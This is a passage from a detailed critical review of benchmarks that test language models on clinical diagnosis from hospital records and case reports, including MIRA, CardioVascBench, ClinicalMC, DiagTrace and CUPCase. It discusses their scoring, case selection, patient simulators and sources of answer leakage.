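| Prognosis | 46.7% | 60.6% | 54.4% |

GPT-5.2 came first overall with 70.9%, and Llama 3.3 70B was the best open model with 67.3%.

The diagnosis task has little in common with clinical diagnosis, because the model must infer a missing diagnosis using only the names of the patient's other diseases, without a complaint, examination or laboratory results. In one of Xie and colleagues' examples, it should infer chronic kidney disease in a patient with type 2 diabetes and diabetic nephropathy, which is kidney damage caused by diabetes. Xie and colleagues describe the task as a measure of models' knowledge of which diseases tend to occur together, so GPT-5.2's score of 72% reflects that knowledge more than an ability to diagnose patients.

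Automation produces so many questions that chance has little effect on the scores, and the questions cover far more diseases than a panel of doctors could. Another hospital can also run the same program on its own records.

The weakness of this method is clinical checking. SemMedDB can be used to check that insulin treats high blood sugar, but not that this patient received insulin for that reason, since doctors also use it to lower dangerously high potassium. The program also takes the absence of a relation from the database as evidence that an answer is wrong. Unusual patients are often left out because no abstract states the relation that made them unusual. Adding questions doesn't fix these problems. If 5% of the relations are faulty, a test of a million questions is as far off as a test of a thousand.

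Xie and colleagues argue that the results support their method because newer and larger models did better, and because matching questions to options by similarity of meaning doesn't explain the strong scores. The similarity result rules out a very crude shortcut. The ranking of models is weak evidence that the questions measure clinical decisions, because almost any test of medical knowledge would put GPT-5.2 above a model with three billion parameters.

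### A thousand admissions chosen at random

In *Rapidly Benchmarking Large Language Models for Diagnosing Comorbid Patients*, Sarvari and Al-fagih (2025) asked models to list every diagnosis for each patient in 1,000 random hospital admissions from MIMIC-IV. The patients had 14.4 ICD codes on average. The input had no history, medicines, physical examination or ECG, so a model had to work mainly from test results.

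With GPT-4.1 as the judge, Gemini 2.5 had the highest hit rate, 97.4% (5,767 of 5,921 diagnoses). The judge excluded the other 8,482 codes, either because no one could infer them from the data or because they weren't diagnoses (homelessness, for example).

Some exclusions are clearly fair. Nobody can diagnose an irregular heart rhythm without an ECG, and Li and colleagues removed unsupported labels from EarlyDx for the same reason. But they chose which labels to remove before they scored any model. In Sarvari and Al-fagih's published examples, the judge first checks whether the model's answer covers a diagnosis, and considers whether the data could support that diagnosis only if the answer missed it. The model therefore gets credit for every diagnosis it finds, but is marked down for a missed one only if the judge decides the data could have supported it.

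As a result, each model has its own denominator:

| Model | Diagnoses found | Diagnoses counted | Hit rate | Found, as a share of all codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 5,767 | 5,921 | 97.4% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,394 | 5,575 | 96.8% | 37% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 5,061 | 5,317 | 95.2% | 35% |
| o4-mini | 4,630 | 5,045 | 91.8% | 32% |

The last column is too harsh because it includes codes for things like unemployment. A fixed list of inferable diagnoses would give figures somewhere in the wide range between the last two columns.

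The choice of judge mattered more than the choice of model. The older GPT-4 Turbo, used as judge, credited GPT-4.1 with 7,229 diagnoses and a hit rate of 99.8%. It accepted "severe obesity" as found because the model had mentioned a kind of respiratory failure that obesity can cause. It also accepted some codes for unemployment. Sarvari and Al-fagih acknowledge that these errors probably inflated the scores, and no doctor reviewed the verdicts in this study.

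They also didn't measure precision, for the sound reason that a correct diagnosis may be missing from the hospital bill. But this means a model can name high blood pressure for every older patient and gain a point whenever it is right, with no penalty when it is wrong.

Random sampling is a strength of this study because the patients have the hospital's real mix of illnesses and a developer can't tune a system to four known answers. Gemini diagnosed heart failure, anaemia and diabetes most often, as one would expect on an ordinary ward.

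A random sample includes few patients with any one uncommon disease. Hager and colleagues found 957 usable cases of appendicitis in all of MIMIC-IV, so a random thousand admissions would include about two. Selecting cases by disease provides enough of them to measure accuracy on appendicitis. A random sample can also show how often a model diagnoses appendicitis in patients who don't have it, if the researchers count these false alarms.

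### Cardiology records from China

Kong, Chen and colleagues (2026) built *CardioVascBench* from the records of one Chinese cardiology department. They started with 8,992 hospital stays and ended with 3,262 cases, 2,174 for training and 1,088 for testing. Each case contains the admission notes, medical history, physical examination, laboratory results and written ECG reports. The model must list the patient's diagnoses in order of importance.

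The reference answer is the hospital's ordered list of discharge diagnoses. Kong and colleagues used a set of programs to match each diagnosis to an ICD-10 code, had five language models vote on doubtful matches, and left the final decision to experienced cardiologists. Doctors therefore had more say in these labels than in those of most automated benchmarks.

The order of the list is hardly tested, however, because 1,052 of the 1,088 test cases have only one reference diagnosis. In 28.8% of the cases, the main diagnosis is a symptom or sign, such as chest pain or palpitations. A model that proposes angina in such a case may well be right about the patient, but its answer won't match the reference.

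These are the results for some of the 36 systems:

| System | Main diagnosis named first | Main diagnosis in first three | Precision | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.1% | 55.6% | 11.4% | 15.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 39.0% | 45.8% | 11.9% | 14.8 |
| Lingshu-7B | 24.7% | 27.7% | 32.0% | 28.2 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 14.6% | 16.5% | 30.8% | 25.6 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B with agent | 46.5% | 46.5% | 53.8% | 46.7 |

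The "agent" is a system that Kong and colleagues built around the model, which looks up a database of heart diseases and passages from clinical guidelines. It has a combined score three times as high as Claude's, although Claude named the main diagnosis first slightly more often. The formula explains why:

combined score = nDCG × (0.7 + 0.3*h*) × precisionᵝ

Here nDCG measures how well the list matches the reference, with more credit for matches near the top. The value of *h* is 1 if the model found the main diagnosis and 0 if it didn't, and β sets how heavily wrong entries count.

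Suppose a patient's only recorded diagnosis is atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. One model gives only that diagnosis, while another lists it first and adds high blood pressure, diabetes, raised cholesterol and mild heart failure from the patient's notes. If nDCG is 1 for both, the first model scores 1. The second has a precision of 0.2, so it scores 0.2 if β is 1 and 0.45 if β is 0.5. Kong and colleagues don't give the value of β they used. All five entries in the second list might be true, and that list might be more useful to a doctor.

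The agent system found the main diagnosis equally often with one answer and with three, which suggests that it usually gives a single diagnosis. Giving one diagnosis is a good strategy when 97% of the cases have a single reference. The instructions may also have confused some models. Kong and colleagues list an inconsistency as an open problem: their protocol allows five diagnoses, their tables use a cut-off of ten, and the surviving Chinese instructions ask for the final main diagnosis.

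The nDCG part is also a poor guide. BioMistral-7B named the main diagnosis first in only 7.6% of cases but had an nDCG of 49, compared with Claude's 65. The measure gives partial credit for answers close in meaning, and most heart diseases are fairly close to one another. The share of cases in which a model names the main diagnosis first is easier to interpret than any of the composite figures.

Even that share should be treated with some caution, because every test record includes the conclusion of an ECG report. For a patient with atrial fibrillation, that conclusion may state the diagnosis. Hager and colleagues removed the conclusions from their radiology reports for this reason. Kong and colleagues note that the records have no time stamps, so nobody can check whether each report came before the diagnosis.

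### Several stages of one stay

*ClinicalMC* follows patients from admission to discharge. The model chooses a department, recommends tests, gives a preliminary diagnosis and plans treatment. For each later phase of the illness, it recommends tests, reassesses the patient and adjusts the treatment. It then gives a final diagnosis. The benchmark has 1,275 Chinese cases from hospital records and 5,804 English cases from published case reports.

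In the main test, the model doesn't have to live with its own earlier decisions. At each stage it gets the recorded answers from the previous stages. When it comes to the final diagnosis, it can read the whole stay, including the doctors' reassessments and treatments. The task is then close to summarising a file. These are the F1 scores for the two diagnoses:

| | English, preliminary | English, final | Chinese, preliminary | Chinese, final |
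|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 34.7 | 93.1 | 32.6 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 31.9 | 58.5 | 12.0 | 44.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning version | 28.1 | 70.9 | 38.0 | 67.4 |
| Baichuan-M2 | 24.8 | 80.2 | 35.7 | 68.5 |
| One medical student, 100 cases | 88.8 | 91.0 | 87.7 | 83.7 |

Most models improve greatly by the end, as expected, because they have more information by then. The differences between models are harder to believe. GPT-4o-mini beats the newer GPT-5-mini by 35 points on the English final diagnosis, yet a model judge rated GPT-5-mini's supporting reasons higher (86.7 against 79.8). GPT-5-mini probably lost points because it gave longer lists or used words missing from the synonym list used to match answers.

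The student's results are odd too. On English treatment plans for the later phases, the student's answers overlapped with the recorded treatment by 92%, while no model exceeded about 10%. Two doctors planning treatment separately would probably not agree that closely. Either the student had a better idea of the expected format or the marking differed, so the scores are poor evidence that the student was more skilled than the models.

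Clinicians checked this benchmark much more thoroughly than a pipeline like EHRBench's can check its own output. Three senior clinicians reviewed 3,000 English and 1,000 Chinese cases, and 93.3% passed on all six criteria, including the diagnosis and the treatment. The builders then corrected by hand the cases that failed.

Their selection of patients is less reassuring, because they removed people who died and, among the English reports, also those who didn't improve or never got a diagnosis. In the Chinese data, removing deaths cut the number of records from 5,106 to 4,179. This excludes patients whose doctors missed the right diagnosis until it was too late, for whom a second reader could matter most.

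Comparing the English and Chinese scores doesn't isolate the effect of language, because the sources differ too. Journal reports are polished accounts of interesting cases, unlike hospital records. CardioVascBench allows a better comparison because Kong and colleagues translated all its test cases into English. Both versions describe the same patients, so a difference in score would come from the language or the translation.

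### One hospital in Boston

*ClinicalMC* lists nine earlier benchmarks for clinical decisions, with their sources. Of the five in English, three are made from hospital records (Hager's dataset, DiReCT and MAP), and all three use MIMIC-IV.

Cao and Zhao's heart patients, Bao and colleagues' emergency admissions, CLIBENCH, EarlyDx and the thousand random admissions also come from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. So do three more recent sets: Schwethelm and colleagues' 10,000 cases with 19 conditions; *MTDiag* (2026), which reuses Hager's 2,400 cases; and *SUP-MIMIC* (2026), which tests how models handle contradictory evidence. That makes eleven benchmarks from one hospital, which also supplied two of EHRBench's three sources.

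If a model does well on all eleven, the results aren't independent confirmations, because the same doctors' writing habits, coders and gaps in the database affect all of them. Boston's doctors can also order a CT scan whenever they want one, so a model tested on their records rarely has to make a diagnosis without one.

EHRBench can compare hospitals directly because the same program made all the questions. The 31 models averaged 58.3% on MIMIC-III and 57.7% on MIMIC-IV, both from Boston, and 55.5% on the Emory records. GPT-5.2 scored less than one point lower on the Emory records than on the Boston ones. Since the Emory data are private, this also suggests that the models gained little from any Boston records in their training data. But codes are the most standardised part of a record, and Emory is another American academic health system, so doctors' written notes from another country would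 be a harder test of transfer.

*BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is much broader, testing 52 models on 87 tasks in nine languages. When given instructions but no worked examples, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o tied for the best average score, 44.2 out of 100. Wu and colleagues contrast this with DeepSeek-R1's 92 on questions from the American medical licensing exam and conclude that models are much weaker on real clinical text.

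The contrast is misleading about diagnosis because many of the tasks involve finding drug names in a note, assigning codes or writing summaries. The average also combines measures that aren't comparable. DeepSeek-R1 scored 87.6 on judging whether one sentence follows from another and 9.9 on assigning codes, though it was the best model at both. Giving the models five worked examples raised the scores of 51 of the 52, and Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 43.8 to 55.5, the highest average in the study. Part of the shortfall therefore came from unfamiliarity with what each dataset's builders wanted.

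BRIDGE is more useful for choosing a model. Gemini 1.5 Pro was best in English, DeepSeek-R1 in Chinese, Spanish, German and Russian, and GPT-4o in Japanese and Norwegian. Medical models trained mainly on English did comparatively badly in other languages. Some of these rankings are based on very few tasks (three each for French, Norwegian and Portuguese), and all the models are now old. Still, a hospital that keeps its records in Spanish has good reason not to choose a model by its results in English.

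*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on diagnosis from a very different hospital. It uses 539 records from Chris Hani Baragwanath Academic Hospital, a large public hospital in Johannesburg. Ten models received the notes, vital signs, laboratory results, scans and radiology reports together and gave one answer per case. Specialist panels made the reference diagnoses, and Rouillard and colleagues used 300 cases from the same panels to test their jury of model judges.

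Each of the ten models scored higher on average than the ward doctors' recorded diagnoses. GPT-5.1 scored highest. The models' average scores varied by less than 15%, although the cost per case varied fiftyfold. Adding the written radiology reports to the images raised scores by about 6%, so the models did fairly well even without a radiologist's description. Some models couldn't process the largest files. The Claude models accepted at most 100 images and answered only about 65% of the cases.

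The comparison with the ward favours the models in one respect. The specialists based their reference diagnoses on the same assembled file that the models read, while the ward doctors had met the patient and may have relied on things they never wrote down. Bassett and colleagues also picked more than half of the 300 cases because the models and the ward disagreed on them, though the results were similar in the other cases.

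These results suggest that models can interpret a complete record from a hospital far from Boston. Bassett and colleagues excluded patients who lacked an essential test, such as a brain scan for a suspected stroke, although doctors in overcrowded public hospitals still have to diagnose them. The results therefore don't extend to the incomplete records that are common where money and scanners are short.

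## Tests that reveal the record step by step

An emergency doctor gathers evidence piece by piece. A benchmark can imitate this by holding back most of the record and releasing each part only when the model requests it. The model chooses which parts to see and in what order, but its choices don't affect the events of the hospital stay, which are already recorded.

Hager and colleagues built their 2,400 abdominal cases mainly for this kind of test. For the invented 24-year-old woman with appendicitis, a run might go like this:

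1. The model reads her history of present illness.
2. It requests a physical examination and learns that her lower right abdomen is tender.
3. It requests a complete blood count. The program returns the first result for each value, including a white cell count of 14.2.
4. It requests an ultrasound. Her doctors never ordered one, so the program replies that it isn't available.
5. It requests a CT scan and receives the radiologist's findings, which describe a dilated appendix.
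6. It stops, names appendicitis and recommends an operation.

The model sees the CT findings only if it requests them, so it can miss the diagnosis by choosing tests poorly or stopping too early. Researchers can also compare its requests with medical guidelines and what the hospital did.

A replay is still much simpler than treating a patient. If the model prescribes antibiotics, the woman's fever doesn't change. The model also gains nothing by waiting, because the dataset has only the first result of each blood test.

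### The first results, from 2024

Hager's team ran the replay with open models derived from Meta's Llama 2, which are now far out of date. Even when given all the information, the models diagnosed less accurately than the four doctors who worked through 80 of the cases. They were even less accurate when they had to request the information themselves.

Their diagnoses could also change when the same results came in a different order, and extra results sometimes made the diagnoses worse. This matters more in a replay than in a whole-record test, because the model sets the order through its own requests. It might diagnose the same patient differently depending on whether it asked for the blood tests or the scan first.

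These results are now mainly of historical interest. They showed that models with good exam scores in 2023 did not do as well when they had to collect evidence, and they gave later researchers a design to build on.

### MIRA

*Towards Autonomous Medical Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) extended the replay to most of an emergency visit. Its system, MIRA, runs on two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and o1-preview. MIRA starts with only the patient's main complaint and must question a patient simulator to get the history. It then uses a simulated hospital record system to request examinations, blood tests, cultures and scans, prescribe medicines, order procedures and finally admit the patient with a diagnosis.

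The cases come from MIMIC-IV and cover eight diseases. A program first selected patients by ICD code, and Ferber and colleagues required the emergency and discharge diagnoses to agree. Physicians then reviewed 600 of these cases and kept 574, two thirds of which have one of the four diseases in Hager's dataset.

Doctors worked through 311 of the cases with the same simulator and the same tools. MIRA named the right disease in 87.8% of them and the doctors in 78.1%, as *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*, summarises the result. These doctors were four board-certified specialists with 7 to 11 years of experience. The supplement by Ferber and colleagues shows where one side was right and the other wrong:

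| Disease | Cases in the full dataset | Only MIRA right | Only the specialists right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appendicitis | 148 | 5 | 0 |
| Cholecystitis | 129 | 4 | 2 |
| Pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung) | 90 | 3 | 2 |
| Diverticulitis | 54 | 6 | 3 |
| Pancreatitis | 52 | 8 | 1 |
| Urinary tract infection | 49 | 11 | 4 |
| Pneumonia | 29 | 8 | 3 |
| Pancreatic cancer | 23 | 3 | 3 |
| All | 574 | 48 | 18 |

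The percentages and totals imply that both sides were right in 225 of the shared cases and both wrong in 20. The 48 to 18 split in the cases only one side got right is very unlikely to be due to chance. There are too few cases of any single disease to establish a difference, although MIRA was ahead or level on all eight.

An earlier group of six doctors, four of them still in specialist training, did worse. MIRA was right and these doctors were wrong in 64 cases, and the reverse was true in 14, which puts the doctors' accuracy at about 72%.

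The scoring was lenient to both sides. A model judge decided only whether the answer named the right disease, so the "complicated appendicitis" of the earlier example would pass. Under the judge's instructions, even "choledocholithiasis with possible cholecystitis" (stones in the bile duct and perhaps an inflamed gallbladder) counts as a correct answer for cholecystitis. The judge ran on GPT-4o, the same model family as MIRA. After a referee objected, a board-certified physician rechecked the judge's decisions and found high agreement, with no tendency to favour MIRA.

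The doctors' 78.1% is the most surprising figure, because the selection rule kept only patients whose emergency diagnosis in the hospital's files matched the final one. Beth Israel's emergency department would therefore score close to 100% on these cases. The specialists in the study were probably not much worse than the doctors in Boston, but they worked through a chat window instead of seeing a patient, and they had to pick every test from a menu. Their score measures how well doctors diagnose under those conditions, and MIRA's lead over them is limited to the same conditions.

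One referee similarly wrote that the researchers had designed the task for an AI agent, not a human. Ferber and colleagues replied that the tools were identical and that they had limited MIRA to 20 conversational turns, while doctors could take as many as they liked. This is a fair answer to the charge of unequal rules, but the same rules can still suit one side better. The first referee had also suggested asking the doctors how realistic they found the simulation. The researchers declined because the doctors would have had to rely on memory, but they listed the missing survey as a limitation.

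### Were the ambiguous patients left out?

*Nature* published the referees' reports and the replies, which include a debate over what the scores mean. Two referees objected that the study left out ambiguous cases, which are common in emergency medicine.

Ferber and colleagues answered that they had removed patients only when the data were incomplete. The team dropped 26 of the 600 cases that physicians reviewed, including 15 with cholecystitis and six with pneumonia. A typical example is a patient transferred with pneumonia whose chest X-ray was taken elsewhere. The patient's doctors in Boston could look at that X-ray, but it never entered the hospital's files, so neither MIRA nor the doctors in the study could have seen it.

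This is a good reason to drop those 26 patients, but it doesn't answer the objection. The researchers had required the two diagnoses to agree before the physicians saw any of the 600 cases. In the same reply, they say they excluded stays in which the diagnosis emerged only days after the patient came in with a quite different complaint. The 26 exclusions therefore don't indicate how many such patients the earlier rule removed. At the Swiss hospital that Ackfeld and colleagues studied, the two diagnoses differed for about one patient in ten.

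The selection rule does make the reference diagnoses more reliable. A referee asked for a panel of emergency physicians to rediagnose some of the patients from the early data alone. Ferber and colleagues instead had one experienced physician do this for 90 cases, about 30% of those shared with the doctors. The physician agreed with the recorded diagnosis in all 90, so the true rate of agreement is probably at least 96%.

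If this physician made each diagnosis without knowing the recorded one, the result also helps explain the doctors' 78.1% accuracy. The early record would have contained enough evidence for a correct diagnosis nearly every time, but the doctors had to find that evidence themselves. Most of their errors would then come from collecting the evidence or from the simulation, and few from interpreting the evidence. But the published reply states only that the physician "evaluated the underlying diagnoses", and a physician who can see the recorded answer is more likely to agree with it.

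MIMIC-IV also lacks full notes for patients who went home from the emergency department, so all 574 patients had been admitted. To test whether MIRA could tell who needed admission, Ferber and colleagues wrote 80 further cases of pneumonia and pulmonary embolism, using MIMIC-IV patients as templates. MIRA didn't send home anyone who needed admission. A system that admitted everybody would achieve the same, so this result has to be read together with how many patients MIRA admitted needlessly.

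### The patient simulator as a perfect historian

The simulator is a language model given the patient's history of present illness and list of home medicines. It is instructed to speak like a layperson, to answer open questions in one to three sentences, and to withhold anything that happened after the patient arrived.

That last instruction deals with a flaw in Hager's version, where the history can include findings from the emergency department. A high white cell count should appear only if MIRA requests the blood test.

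A referee argued that the simulator was still a "perfect historian". It draws on the discharge summary, a tidy account that a doctor writes afterwards, so it presents the symptoms more clearly than a sick and frightened person would. MIRA's measured accuracy might therefore be too high.

In response, Ferber and colleagues tested the simulator at length:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Audit of all 933 conversations (311 cases, with MIRA and two groups of doctors) for early disclosure of the diagnosis | None found |
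| The same audit for results that a patient could have known before arriving | 31 conversations (3.3%) |
| 880 attempts to trick the simulator into naming diseases | No diagnosis disclosed |
| 622 questions asked again in other words | Answers consistent in 99.4% |
| The original answers compared with the written history | Faithful in 99.3% of those that could be checked |

The tricks included claiming to be the head of department and asking for a poem that hints at the disease. There were no leaks in 933 conversations, so the true leak rate is probably below 0.4%.

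Of the 31 conversations that mentioned earlier results, 14 concerned pancreatic cancer, 11 urinary tract infection and six pulmonary embolism. Patients with pancreatic cancer often arrive after a scan elsewhere, and earlier results came up in 22% of the conversations about that disease. For these patients, MIRA could also open a summary of outside scans and biopsies, so in some cases it only had to read a diagnosis that another hospital had nearly made. Hager and colleagues excluded transferred patients whose histories already named the disease. However, pancreatic cancer makes up only 4% of the dataset, and MIRA did not outperform the specialists on it.

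The audits are convincing evidence that the simulator doesn't name the disease. But the referee worried that somebody who knew the diagnosis had already chosen which symptoms to write down. An audit that compares the simulator's answers with the written history can't detect this, because the doctor selected what went into that history.

The rule for missing symptoms makes this worse, because the simulator must deny any symptom that the history doesn't mention. Suppose a model asks the woman with appendicitis whether it hurts to urinate. Her history doesn't mention it, so the simulator answers no. The real woman may well have had pain when urinating, which an inflamed appendix near the bladder can cause, and the doctor may have left it out because by then it seemed irrelevant. The simulated patient therefore has fewer misleading symptoms than the real one, and the model can mistake each "no"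 for evidence. The audit counts such a denial as faithful.

Ferber and colleagues also replied that nobody has an accepted measure of how coherent real patients are. They cited an older study of emergency departments in which patients spoke for about 12 seconds before a doctor interrupted, and only about 20% finished their opening statement. Doctors therefore shape every history through their questions. In a sample of 80 simulated conversations, fewer than half of the patients' remarks were relevant to the diagnosis, and those that were relevant were mostly spread through the conversation.

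They also gave the simulator six attitudes or difficulties, such as strong anxiety, a language barrier, a conviction of being healthy or a conviction of having cancer. MIRA's accuracy stayed about the same over 480 runs, which is useful evidence that it isn't easily misled by a patient's manner. However, the facts behind the answers still came from the same edited history.

Their best argument is that the doctors talked to the same simulator, so if it made the cases easier, it did so for MIRA and the doctors alike. This supports the comparison more than it supports the 87.8%, which is probably higher than MIRA would reach with real patients. The comparison may still be slightly unfair to the doctors, because the simulation removes cues they normally use and MIRA never had, such as how ill a patient looks and signs of hesitation or pain.

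The usual alternative is to have human actors play the patients. Google tested AMIE, its conversational diagnostic system, this way in 159 scenarios. AMIE's first answer was right in 78% of cases, compared with 66% for 20 primary care physicians, who had to use an unfamiliar text chat. Ferber and colleagues point out that these actors are often medical students or nurse practitioners working from a script, so they may be unrealistically clear too. Actors also cost far more than a language model, which makes it hard to run hundreds of cases or repeat them exactly.

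*On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* adapts MIRA's framework, including its simulator design, for systems that run entirely on local computers. It uses the framework for both MIMIC-IV cases and another benchmark, VivaBench. Any weakness in how the simulator handles missing symptoms may therefore affect more than one set of scores.

### More blood tests than the doctors

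MIRA requested 51.1% of the blood values that the hospital had measured in each patient's first 24 hours, compared with 28.3% for the specialists and 34.6% for the less experienced group. Ferber and colleagues at first presented MIRA's higher rate as thoroughness. A referee objected that an agent which gains accuracy this way is "not necessarily intelligent — it is just expensive". Needless tests can also reveal harmless abnormalities that lead to more needless tests.

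The researchers replied that the typical difference was seven blood values per patient, out of about 36 that the hospital had measured. MIRA still requested only about half of what the patients' real doctors had. Extra blood values are cheap, but extra scans are expensive and can expose patients to radiation. MIRA didn't order more scans than the doctors did. Measured against the hospital's own choices, the rate of extra scans was higher for the specialists than for MIRA in 130 of the 311 cases, and higher for MIRA in 22.

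Some of the difference in blood tests probably comes from how the tests are ordered. In a hospital, a doctor orders a "complete blood count" with one click and gets a full set of values. Hager's program works the same way. In the MIRA study, everyone had to choose individual values from a list of about 250. The researchers did this so that nobody could match the hospital's tests just by clicking on a panel. But ticking 20 boxes takes a doctor time and patience, while a language model can list 20 names at once.

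It isn't clear that the extra blood tests produced MIRA's lead. If they had, the lead should be largest where the difference in testing was largest. But the specialists came closest to MIRA in blood testing on urinary tract infection, which also had the most cases that only MIRA got right. These numbers are small, though, and urine tests matter more than blood tests for that disease. Giving MIRA and the specialists the same budget for tests would check this directly. Ferber and colleagues suggest adding a second agent that tracks costs and can block requests of little value, but they haven't tested it.

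Another of their measures shows how easily a score can reflect the task's instructions. In the first version of the paper, MIRA listed 94.6% of the medicines that patients took at home, and the doctors listed 5.1%. Emergency doctors commonly write "continue home medications", which the scoring program counted as no match. The referee objected that the gap measured obedience to the instructions MIRA was given, not clinical competence. The researchers then gave doctors full credit for that phrase, moved the comparison to the supplement and described it as a test of documentation. Even then, the specialists' figure was only 12.5%, because many had written down part of the list and left the rest for the ward.

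### Tests that nobody performed

A replay can return only what the hospital recorded, so when MIRA requests a test that the patient never had, the program returns "N/A" or a message that the examination couldn't be performed. The first referee objected that this is unrealistic, since a doctor who orders a blood test normally gets a result.

Ferber and colleagues defend the "N/A" rule as a safeguard. The alternative is to have a language model invent a plausible result, as in SDBench, a benchmark built from published case reports. To do this well, the model would have to account for the patient's other diseases and the interactions among all their medicines. Some of the patients took more than 30 medicines. One wrong value could mislead every later decision, and doctors would find the invented values very hard to check. The researchers add that real tests also sometimes give no result, because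 samples get spoiled and machines break down.

In MIMIC-IV, a test result is usually missing because the doctors saw no need for the test, so its absence reveals something about what they thought. The comparison with a broken machine doesn't fit most of these missing results, because a machine breaks down regardless of what is wrong with the patient.

An invented example shows how strong the hint can be. Suppose a model gives a breathless patient a 30% chance of a clot in the lung and requests a CT scan of the lung's arteries. Say the hospital's doctors ordered that scan for 90% of the patients who had a clot and for 10% of similar patients who didn't. "N/A" is then nine times as likely without a clot as with one:

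chance of a clot after "N/A" = (0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.03 / 0.66 ≈ 5%

The probability falls from 30% to about 5% without any medical finding. The model has in effect copied the doctors' judgement that a clot was unlikely.

The way MIRA's cases were selected can make the hint even stronger. For each disease, Ferber and colleagues kept only patients who had the tests needed to diagnose it, such as lipase (a pancreatic enzyme in the blood) for pancreatitis. If a request for lipase returns "N/A", the patient can't be one of the 52 with pancreatitis. A model that sees one case at a time can't detect this rule, but a developer who adjusts a system on these cases could build it in unintentionally. The existence of a result is also a hint, since doctors rarely scan the lung's arteries unless they suspect a clot.

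Inventing the missing results removes this hint, because every request gets an answer. But invented results may be wrong, and they can still reveal the diagnosis. The model that writes them must be given the diagnosis to keep them consistent with it, and may then make them fit too neatly. If it always writes "normal" instead, it will sometimes create false evidence against the correct disease.

"N/A" is safer when researchers want every fact in the case to be real, while invented results are better for studying how a model plans its tests. With "N/A", builders could weaken the hint by withholding some recorded results at random. If they hid 30% of these results in the example above, "N/A" would lower the chance of a clot only to about 15%. This would make the cases harder, but the model would get less help from the doctors' unspoken opinions.

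In the MIRA study, a request for a test that isn't in the record returns "N/A", but the simulated patient answers "no" when asked about a symptom the record doesn't mention. Answering "I'm not sure" would reflect the gap in the record more accurately, although real patients usually know whether something hurts.

### DiagTrace

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *DiagTrace* that 25–35% of models' requests returned nothing from the case. Their benchmark is unusual in telling the model the final diagnosis at the start, which separates collecting evidence from interpreting it. The model then has up to 15 turns to find the evidence that led the patient's doctors to that diagnosis.

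The 510 cases come from published case reports in eight specialties, not from hospital records. The language model GPT-4.1 mini split each report into about 12 events, such as a scan, a biopsy or the response to a treatment. The same model then answers requests, releasing one matching event at a time. Two people compared 52 of the events with the original articles. One judged that the articles supported 50 of them, and the other judged that they supported all 52.

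The four models tested are newer than those in MIRA, though they were no longer among the strongest by late 2026. These are the results on the 225 cases that all four completed:

| | Share of events found | Average turns used | Requests that returned nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.5% | 11.3 | 27.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 66.1% | 10.3 | 25.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.5% | 11.9 | 34.8% |
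| GPT-4.1 mini | 57.7% | 9.9 | 35.1% |

Even when they had the diagnosis, the models missed at least a third of the recorded evidence. They usually stopped before their turns ran out, so the turn limit doesn't fully explain the missed evidence. GPT-4.1 mini had also built the cases and answered the requests, but this gave it no visible advantage.

Wang, Yang and colleagues compared the models with a fixed checklist of requests, which was the same for every patient and did not change with the replies. On 16 cases, with equal numbers of turns, Kimi found 21 percentage points more of the evidence than the checklist and Gemini 16 points more. Claude's lead of 10 points and GPT-4.1 mini's lead of two could be due to chance. Much of a respectable replay score may therefore come from asking for the usual tests in the usual order. The MIRA study has no checklist baseline.

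The models requested pathology in 74–86% of the cases where the report had it, but a physical examination in only 25–42%. Omitting the examination would be a serious fault in a real emergency department, but it may be partly sensible here, because a model that already knows the patient has a particular cancer learns more from the biopsy than from an abdominal examination. Telling the model the diagnosis removes one source of error but also changes which information is worth requesting.

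Another weakness is that the reference path follows the order in which the article presents events, and both human reviewers found places where the extracted events didn't match that order. Case reports also leave out tests that didn't help with the diagnosis, so a model that asks for a sensible test with a normal result may get no credit.

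## Tests built from published case reports

The cases in DiagTrace and several larger benchmarks come from medical journals. Doctors publish case reports when a patient's disease was rare, a common disease looked unusual or a treatment had an unexpected effect. They write them once they know the diagnosis, which a biopsy, culture or genetic test has usually confirmed.

Nobody would publish a report of the invented 24-year-old woman's ordinary appendicitis, but her surgeons might if they had found a fish bone in her appendix. Their report would then probably leave out most of her normal blood results and mention that she had eaten sea bass two days earlier, which her emergency doctor had no reason to write down. The diagnosis would be certain because the surgeons had seen the bone, but the report would give readers a clue that nobody had recognised until after the operation.

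### From article to test case

*CUPCase* (Perets, Ben Shoham and colleagues, 2025) uses the "case presentation" section of reports from one open journal, with most of the editing done by language models. *Benchmarking LLMs on Authentic Cases from Medical Journals* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces ClinBench, which 30 medical students helped build. *MedReaMM* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also includes the medical images, and doctors checked every case.

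| | CUPCase | ClinBench | MedReaMM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | *Journal of Medical Case Reports*, 2012–2020 | PubMed Central, a free archive of articles | Leading journals such as *The Lancet*, and teaching websites |
| Cases | 3,562 | 2,014, from about 40,000 reports | 625, from 2,867 reports |
| Who removes the answer | GPT-4o-mini | Medical students | Two language models, then medical students |
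| Checks | Samples of 35 cases | Students, then physicians on a sample | Two senior physicians on every case |
| Task | Choose among four options, or answer freely | Choose among 6–10 options | List ten diagnoses in order |

Liu and colleagues kept only reports with a patient history, test results, a diagnosis, a treatment plan and at least one medical image. This requirement, like Hager's rule that every patient must have had a scan, restricts the benchmark to people whose doctors investigated them thoroughly.

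A case report may name the disease many times, so test builders have many mentions to delete. Perets and colleagues prompted GPT-4o-mini to remove every explicit mention of the diagnosis and everything that happened after it. When they checked 35 cases, five still named the disease. They ran the model again with instructions that named the disease to remove, and found no mentions in another 35 cases. With a sample that small, up to about 8% of the cases could still name the disease, or nearly 300 in the whole dataset.

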